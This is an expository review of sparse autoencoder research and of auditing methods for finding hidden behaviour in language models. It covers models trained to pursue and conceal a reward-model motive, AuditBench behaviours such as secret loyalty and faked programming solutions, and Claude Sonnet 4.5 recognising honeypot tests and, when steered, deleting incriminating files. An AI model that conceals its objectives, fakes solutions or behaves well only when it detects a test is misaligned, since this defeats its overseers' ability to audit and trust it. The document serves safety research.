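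In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead replaced the descriptions with tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched SAE units to these tags and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these units scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But simple tags such as "baseball" are easier targets than many of the old descriptions, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also used LoRA's old score instead of training it on the new tags, so SAEs may not have caught up. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made little difference, so it remains unclear which part of the selection matters most. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the units most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best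 method either.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) does report an advantage for SAE steering over a prompt. Its method adjusts 100 units at once, and on Gemma-2-9B it scored higher than the prompt in five of seven modes. The task was different from AxBench, and the reported score for each mode is the best from a search over 17 steering strengths and two values of another setting, so some of the advantage could be luck.

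The later work therefore overturns part of the AxBench result. SAEs steer much better than Wu and colleagues found, perhaps nearly as well as low-compute fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that they beat prompting in general. Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That explains why prompting works better, but it is not a reason to use an SAE instead. The case for steering would be stronger on a task where prompts fail, but AxBench did not include one.

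### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is a more natural use for a method that works on a model's internals. It means removing some of the model's knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, while leaving the rest intact. If an SAE has separate units for the dangerous topics, a developer might be able to disable those units without affecting the model's other knowledge.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. They then looked for units that were often active on hazardous texts and rarely active on Wikipedia articles.

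Setting a unit to zero had almost no effect. To change the answers, the researchers had to force the unit to a large negative value whenever it fired. In one case, they used a unit for natural selection and adaptation on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the unit at zero, the model still gave the correct answer with more than 99% confidence. With the unit at about −20, it gave a wrong answer with equal confidence. This is hard to call forgetting, and the knowledge was still in the weights.

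Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE method with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous texts and preserve them on ordinary ones. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method did more damage on unrelated multiple-choice questions, although it seemed to do less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening with them would have to change considerably. But after RMU, one of the models chose option A on 62% of the hazardous questions, so part of its apparent forgetting may have been a failure to answer multiple-choice questions properly.

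A different intervention reversed the ranking within six months. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, kept the idea of forcing selected units to negative values but did so only when the whole prompt looked dangerous. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, they computed

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens on which any selected unit is active}}{T}$$

and intervened only if $\rho$ exceeded the value that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. A stray mention of a virus in a history question therefore changes nothing. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 100% to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU reached 50.0% and Farrell and colleagues' method 59.2%. All three kept about 99% accuracy on the unrelated questions.

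This is probably the best result for SAEs on a task where they had previously done worse than other methods, but it is less clear that the result required an SAE. Most of the improvement over Farrell and colleagues came with a classifier that decides when to intervene, and a linear probe can also classify prompts. Muhamed and colleagues compared their method with six others, but none of them combined a probe with an equally crude way of spoiling the answer.

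### Why a probe has an advantage when the concept is known

Detecting a concept is the task on which researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods most thoroughly, and a linear probe has a built-in advantage there. Consider a detector made from one SAE unit. The unit's activity is $f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, and the detector flags a text when $f_j$ is above some threshold $t$, where $t$ is zero or more. This happens exactly when

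$$w_j \cdot x > t - b_j$$

which is itself a linear probe with the weights $w_j$. The difference is that SAE training chooses the weights to reconstruct activations in general, while probe training chooses them for the task at hand. The best linear probe must do at least as well on data of the same kind, because it could use $w_j$ if nothing better existed.

Combining several SAE units can express a few patterns that a linear probe can't. But an SAE computes its units from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and if the reconstruction is imperfect, some information has been lost. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that this is probably why SAEs have done poorly at detection.

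A probe on SAE units could still outperform one on the full activation (a dense probe) if the labelled examples are too few or unlike the cases the probe will be used on. A dense probe has thousands of weights, and some of them may fit patterns that hold only in the training data. A probe on 16 SAE units fits only 17 numbers (16 weights and a bias), so it should learn fewer of these patterns if each unit stands for a real concept.

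### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in 2025. The team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted a practical task where SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful requests, including those that come with a jailbreak. The team labeled each request by what the user wanted, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

The researchers expected the SAE probes to do worse than dense probes on data like the training set, but better on data that differed from it. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own unit or small group of units. A probe limited to a few units would then have to rely on those concepts, while a dense probe could also learn quirks of the training prompts.

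The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked best. The training set contained 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The out-of-distribution set contained 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, they also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. A detector that reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts.

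The dense probe was almost perfect, even on the out-of-distribution set, and the best single SAE unit did worse. The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on real conversations with the model. This helped a lot, and in some cases the best single unit came close to the dense probe, but it did not match it.

They then let the SAE probe combine 2 to 50 units, chosen in two ways. With five or more units, it was also nearly perfect on data like the training set. It did worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the dense probe still did well. The researchers had predicted that the SAE probe would have the advantage there.

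It's difficult to say why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be describing the model correctly while the probe combines many concepts into a useful detector. Or the model may have a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. The researchers found that a dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

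The SAEs also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the units that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones appeared to respond to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a detector could have scored well using punctuation alone. The researchers removed this and similar formatting differences before the main comparison. That made the comparison a little unfair to the SAEs, because the dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

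The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, based on this result and several others. The dense probe's strong performance was probably the most immediately useful finding, because the probe can monitor a model for harmful requests using very little compute.

### Probing under difficult conditions

One task might simply suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They expected SAE probes to do worse when data were plentiful, so they concentrated on four conditions that make it hard to train a probe:

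- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** as few as 5% of the examples in one class.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Covariate shift:** test prompts that differ systematically from the training prompts, for example because the researchers translated them.

With so many datasets, SAE probes were bound to beat the baselines on some by chance. The researchers therefore simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test data. They trained five kinds of baseline, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on the ordinary activations, picked the one that scored best on separate validation data, and recorded its score on the test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, the second score should be higher.

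Adding SAE probes didn't help when data were plentiful, scarce or imbalanced. With plentiful data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly. This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted prompts the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better.

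In one failure under covariate shift, an SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The unit had learned the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one at all, but its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that it was specific to English.

Several results had looked good for SAEs at first. The basic SAE probe used only the last token of each prompt, and it beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The researchers then let it use the highest value that each unit reached anywhere in the prompt. Its share of wins rose to 19.6% on the 60 datasets they tested, which seemed to support an earlier report from Anthropic that SAE probes had a slight advantage. But the baseline was still reading only the last token. They gave it access to the whole prompt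 too, with a probe of the form

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training chooses both $v$, which detects the concept, and $q$, which decides how much attention each token gets. The SAE's share of wins dropped to 8.7%. More than half of its apparent success had come from a weak opponent.

The researchers also used an SAE to find flaws in two datasets, and later found the same flaws with logistic regression. One SAE unit led them to wrong labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Another showed them that, in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. However, the single grammar unit was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

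The study also compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024. When data was plentiful, newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Improvements in reconstruction over that period produced at most a small gain on this task.

The study's main weakness is that it read every concept from the same layer. If the model represents some concepts more clearly at other layers, using a single layer would do more harm to a probe that can use only a few units than to one that can combine weak signals from the whole activation. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, but nobody has ruled out that it explains some of it.

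*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the negative result and offers an explanation. On eight text datasets, SAE probes and linear probes had the same average accuracy, 92.21%, with a very small model, Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE probe was a percentage point worse. The researchers then tried DL-FISTA, an older technique that also describes activations as sparse combinations of directions, but solves for the best combination for each input instead of using a trained encoder. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six, although its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points.

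To find out what was wrong with the SAEs, the researchers built artificial activations from known features and tested the probes on combinations of features that had not appeared in training. The technique was right about 97% of the time when it used the true directions, but did no better than the SAE itself when it used the directions an SAE had learned. The main problem was therefore that the SAE's directions were often wrong.

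This experiment also shows a limit to the linear probe's advantage. The probe has all the information in the activation, but it can only draw a straight boundary, which may not be enough when features overlap. The researchers estimate that for a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, linear methods would need about 20,000 dimensions to read the concepts reliably, while methods that exploit sparsity would need about 920. Many models have a few thousand dimensions, so in principle a good sparse method could beat linear probes by a wide margin. On the artificial data, a sparse method did win, 92% to 83%, when there were at most 500 features. With thousands of features, DL-FISTA learned poor directions too. The tests on real models did not include new combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether the same advantage exists there.

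### What the failures show

The DeepMind results started a public argument between Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. Nanda was also the senior author of Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

Nanda regarded the probing experiments as a test of two hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and that they would break activations down completely. Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with a readable unit for everything in the activation, might not produce probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. That may be false, but this would not be a failure of SAEs. Marks would have considered it a fair test of interpretability if a person had read the descriptions of the units and decided which ones the probe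 could use.

Nanda replied that the change of mind did not depend on this experiment. Attempts at several practical tasks had failed, SAEs had turned out to have technical faults such as absorption, and most successes were in narrow or contrived settings. Nanda argued that finding uses for SAEs should have been easier if they were as good as people had hoped. Nanda would also have been satisfied with SAE probes that nearly matched the dense probe, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

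Marks accepted much of this but thought some of the evidence supported a broader conclusion. If an ordinary method, one that involves no understanding of the model's internals, beats an SAE at some task, this suggests that the task didn't need interpretability. The result should therefore lower one's opinion of the whole field, not only of SAEs. Marks counts most linear probes as ordinary methods because people use them as classifiers and never examine the direction they find. If another interpretability method beats the SAE, the result favors one part of the field over another but doesn't count against the field as a whole.

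Marks seems to be right about what the harmful-intent study tested. A perfect account of the model's concepts would make a good detector of harmful intent only if harmful intent were one of those concepts or a simple combination of a few. Barin-Pacela and colleagues met this condition in their artificial data by defining the label as the strength of a single feature, and the correct directions produced detectors that generalised almost perfectly. Their result supports Nanda's suspicion that SAEs learn the wrong directions, but it doesn't show whether better directions would have helped with harmful intent.

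Nanda's argument from many failures is stronger than any one of the experiments, but the failures are less independent than they look. Members of the DeepMind team worked on the harmful-intent study and on the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and Farrell and colleagues. For their main results, all three studies and AxBench used SAEs from a single public collection, Gemma Scope, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected every comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests with other SAEs on a Llama model, which makes such a fault less likely to explain the probing results. Bias against SAEs is an unlikely explanation, since the DeepMind team had trained Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to succeed.

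Marks also said that interpretability should have a real advantage when nobody can collect examples that isolate the thing they want to detect or remove. Marks and others had earlier trained a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always went together, a setup similar to SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test. No labelled example could show the classifier which of the two to use, but a person could read the descriptions of the SAE units and switch off those related to gender, and this worked. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than expected, but still thought that harder versions would need interpretability. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up much in practice, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could put it into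 collecting better data.

Peng and colleagues give a simpler account of when SAEs should be useful. In all the tasks on which SAEs had done worse than simpler methods, the researcher names the concept to detect, steer towards or unlearn at the start. SAEs should be better at finding concepts that nobody has named. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on some headlines and not others. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts to check against the clicks. The concept that matters may be a familiar one, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know was relevant.

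This fits most of the evidence above, including the good results in finding dataset flaws, which nobody had known to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could reveal the same flaws, but they applied it to the texts after they had already found the flaws with the SAE. Recognising a known flaw in a probe's output is much easier than noticing an unknown one, so their check doesn't show that someone using only logistic regression would have noticed the flaws.

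## Blinded tests of finding hidden behaviour in models

Nobody can name a model's secret motive in advance, so a probe can't be trained to find it until someone guesses what it is. Prompting works best when people happen to ask about the right thing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to look inside the model, because interpretability tools can pick up information that the model has but leaves out of its output. Many researchers therefore expect interpretability to be better at discovering unknown concepts than it has been at detecting known ones.

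In these tests, an investigator can use simpler methods, such as talking to the model or searching its training data, so an interpretability tool has to find something those methods miss.

Researchers use auditing games to compare tools for finding hidden behaviour in models. One group trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the behaviour, it can count how often investigators succeed with and without a given tool.

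### A model with a hidden motive

Much of the later work builds on a game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model in the game, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was meant to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the models that grade answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained to do this. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

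Investigators had to find the motive that explained the chocolate, the missing medical advice and dozens of other oddities, so noticing one oddity was not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded human teams succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the successful work involved inspecting active SAE features, but SAEs were only one of several techniques in use. With four teams, it is hard to say how much any technique contributed, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test.

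Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, got around this by replacing the people with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. It won 13% of its games. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. They had developed the agent on this same game, so its win rates may overstate how well it would do on others.

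Later results suggested that the SAEs might have been doing much the same job as the search. The agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first kind of SAE is a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. An SAE they trained only on generic text found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them, and it did not reliably help their own agent win.

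Plain search did very well when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. The agent often searched for something like "reward model" and found them almost immediately. It did worse when it could search all of the training data, because it assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

In this game, the strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a setting where a search engine could also find the answer in the training data. That comparison matters less for an outside auditor without access to that data, or when a real motive doesn't come from documents that state it openly. But an SAE that depends on such documents would probably struggle in the second case too.

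### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Tests on a single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. They took 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. Without this step, the document-trained models confessed on about half of the test prompts.

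The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each tested model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
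|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that generates many varied prompts and runs them all.

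None of the five interpretability tools came close to these results overall. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

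Interpretability tools did help in particular cases. One hidden behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and regulation that gave the agent a topic to ask about. But with the helper, text completion and prefilling each found it in 15 runs. Another behaviour is giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and none of the interpretability tools helped to find it. User sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

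The equal budgets of 25,000 tokens counted only what the investigator itself wrote, not the tools' output or the helper's work, so some of the black-box tools' lead may come from extra computation. The lead also depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. Text completion reached 86.6% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, presumably because a model trained on documents about itself will write more of them. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

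AuditBench also doesn't penalize false alarms, since the investigator gets ten guesses and every model is hiding something. Anthropic tested for false alarms in a smaller game in January 2026, in which a person working with an automated agent had to say which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to avoid detection. The game also tested the audit as a whole, so it doesn't measure what any one tool added.

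### Why a good tool may not help

Before the main experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools without an investigator. They applied a tool to a model and asked a language model whether the tool's output contained information that would reveal the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but gave an investigator little help, or even made the investigator's results worse. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

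The simplest explanation is that investigators don't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without the helper, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the start of the model's response often used words the model would probably have produced anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only chatted, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Steering towards honesty was worse, because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

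Finally, investigators may see the right evidence and not understand it. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a good clue for someone who already knows the answer, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. They also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that gets more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agents took this for ordinary flattery.

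Under-use may decrease with better investigators. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and the study predicts that the choice of set-up will matter less as agents improve. The problem with clues is more general, because a judge who knows the hidden behaviour can immediately see why a feature is relevant, while the investigator has to pick that feature out of a long list.

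Papers on several newer methods report strong results without this harder test. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the next-token predictions of the Marks model with those of a reference model and finds words, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", that match the Marks model's planted biases. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trains an SAE on the part of a model's activations that features shared with other models don't explain. The researchers ranked features by contrasting prompts that bring out the planted objective with prompts that don't, and the feature for that objective came first in all six runs. However, an investigator could choose such prompts only after working out roughly what the objective was.

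### Methods that describe activations in words

If investigators struggle to interpret lists of features, a tool that writes in plain language should be easier to use. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On four auditing tasks, the best oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) matched or beat all the earlier interpretability methods, and on three of the four they also matched or beat the best black-box method. In AuditBench, activation oracles and a form of steering were the two strongest interpretability tools, and the oracles beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. With the same token budget for the investigator, the oracles still did worse than the black-box tools with a helper.

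A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question about it. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on the Marks model with an investigator that couldn't see the model's training data. According to Anthropic, the investigator won 12% to 15% of its games with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read an NLA description that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA's training data didn't include the invented documents.

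This is probably the best result so far for interpretability in an auditing game, because the NLA revealed something that conversation and SAEs mostly missed and that the investigator couldn't look up. But the researchers had help a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned many of the individual biases but never the motive. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but probably favours NLAs. The investigator did not find significantly more of the odd habits with an NLA. The NLA mainly helped the investigator connect a habit it had already found to the motive.

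An NLA's training score, like an SAE's reconstruction error, is a technical metric that can improve without the method becoming more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that five tests of how informative the descriptions were all improved as reconstruction did. But *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this held for only about the first 100 steps of training. Over the next 400 steps, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful to an auditor are replaced by details that help more in rebuilding the activation.

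Qwen was better at identifying the period of a book, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essayist from the NLA's descriptions than from the original texts, so the NLA was revealing knowledge that Qwen had but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate using only the texts. An auditor who has a strong enough model to read the texts may not need the descriptions, at least for facts about the text.

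### Planted and natural behaviour

All of these games depend on planted behaviours, and the training used to plant them leaves traces in the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's activations before that training from its activations afterwards. The difference revealed the subject of the training even on seemingly unrelated text, in 33 models of up to 32 billion weights. An agent given this information did much better than one using black-box methods. The researchers treated the result as a warning, because ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker traces.

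Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a behaviour is planted affects whether it is found. They gave models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that a quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers instead trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model with the quirk, the rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise. A tool's score on a planted behaviour therefore depends a good deal on how the behaviour was planted. These models had only about a billion weights, and nobody has repeated the comparison on large ones.

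Planting a behaviour can help black-box methods too, as text completion shows, so the games aren't necessarily unfair to them. But either kind of tool might do worse on a behaviour that nobody planted.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested interpretability tools on natural behaviours. A system looked for odd responses to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Adding activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs did not improve its predictions over the conversation alone. Across every setting tested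 on Gemma, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004.

They suggest that the results differ from those of the games because a planted secret shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a hidden word that appears nowhere in the conversation. In a natural case, the cause is usually already in the prompt, along with everything else. The tools' output generally described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of cases.

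This is strong evidence about explaining behaviour but less direct evidence about discovery, because Opus was judging a cause that somebody had already proposed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reply that proposing causes may be the easy part. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, their first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts.

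The test has only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. It also starts after someone has noticed the odd behaviour, whereas an auditor may have thousands of unremarkable conversations and not know which to ask about. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept that tools could still help scan large numbers of transcripts, but their experiments don't measure this.

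## Uses on frontier models

A developer about to release a model has to make sense of puzzling test results in limited time, and it can use any method that helps. Unlike in an auditing game, there is no planted secret to find and no answer key. Some developers, mainly Anthropic, have published cases from this work. These cases are better evidence than auditing games of whether looking inside a model changes what a developer knows or does, but they seldom show whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

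### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which a model working on its own could gain something by misbehaving. In one, the model can delete files that show its misconduct before a compliance scan finds them. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of the honeypots that the scenario looked like a test.

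A perfect score on a safety test is weak evidence if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the replies that mention one isn't enough. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, researchers looked for this recognition in the activations. They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On the tests for misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the growth couldn't come from the model's own remarks about tests.

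They then steered the model away from this recognition by subtracting a direction from the activation at every token. Ten directions came from SAE features, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, the direction was the activation at the end of one prompt minus the activation at the end of the other. On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave.

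| Test | Replies that mention a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any large enough change to a model's activations might make it behave badly, so the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE directions of the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced the remarks about tests less and never led to misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test.

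The 8% is much less certain. It's the highest rate from any of the 14 directions, most of which produced between 0% and 5%. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. Even ignoring this selection, 8 cases in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's rate. The true effect of recognition could also be larger than 8%, because steering may have suppressed only part of it.

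It is also unclear exactly what the steering removed. A direction might combine recognition of tests with something about ethics. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, since the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the compliance scan, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files without writing anything about the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. However, the unsteered model had refused in that scenario without mentioning a test, so the change suggests it had silently recognised one.

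Most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 was probably real. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, far more often than Sonnet 4.5 did even with steering. The commentator thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that scores also improved on tests the model had no way to distinguish from ordinary use.

Interpretability researchers have drawn different lessons from the audit. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, praises it as research with real impact, but stresses that it worked by just subtracting the difference between activations on a pair of prompts. Nanda thinks the audit gained nothing from the years spent trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. The steering results mostly support this. In a separate set of longer, automated conversations, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from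 the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content, and the other from the pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios. The SAE direction had no clear advantage, although training an SAE takes far more work than writing two sentences. The comparison wasn't exact, because the researchers gave all the SAE directions the same length but let the lengths of the others vary.

The SAE was more useful for discovery, since it showed that recognition had grown during training without anyone specifying a direction in advance. But the model's own remarks had shown much the same thing, and so had another method that needs only the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. It exaggerates the difference between the newer model's scores $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and the older model's scores $\ell_{\text{old}}$:

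$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 in this way made the remarks about tests more frequent, and they often came earlier in the reply.

The audit changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests more than it changed the model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of safety testing. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results from one set of tests. According to a passage from that model's system card quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic no longer trusted those tests to show how the model behaves in real situations. It cited the model's open remarks about being tested, and inferred from them that the model also commonly recognised tests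 without saying so. Reading the replies, without examining the model's internals, would have supported the same decision.

### Turning activations into text

With steering, the researchers had to guess in advance which directions mattered. The NLA, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, lets them read a description of an activation first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They run the model on a text and record its activation $h$ at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
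2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation $z$.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation.
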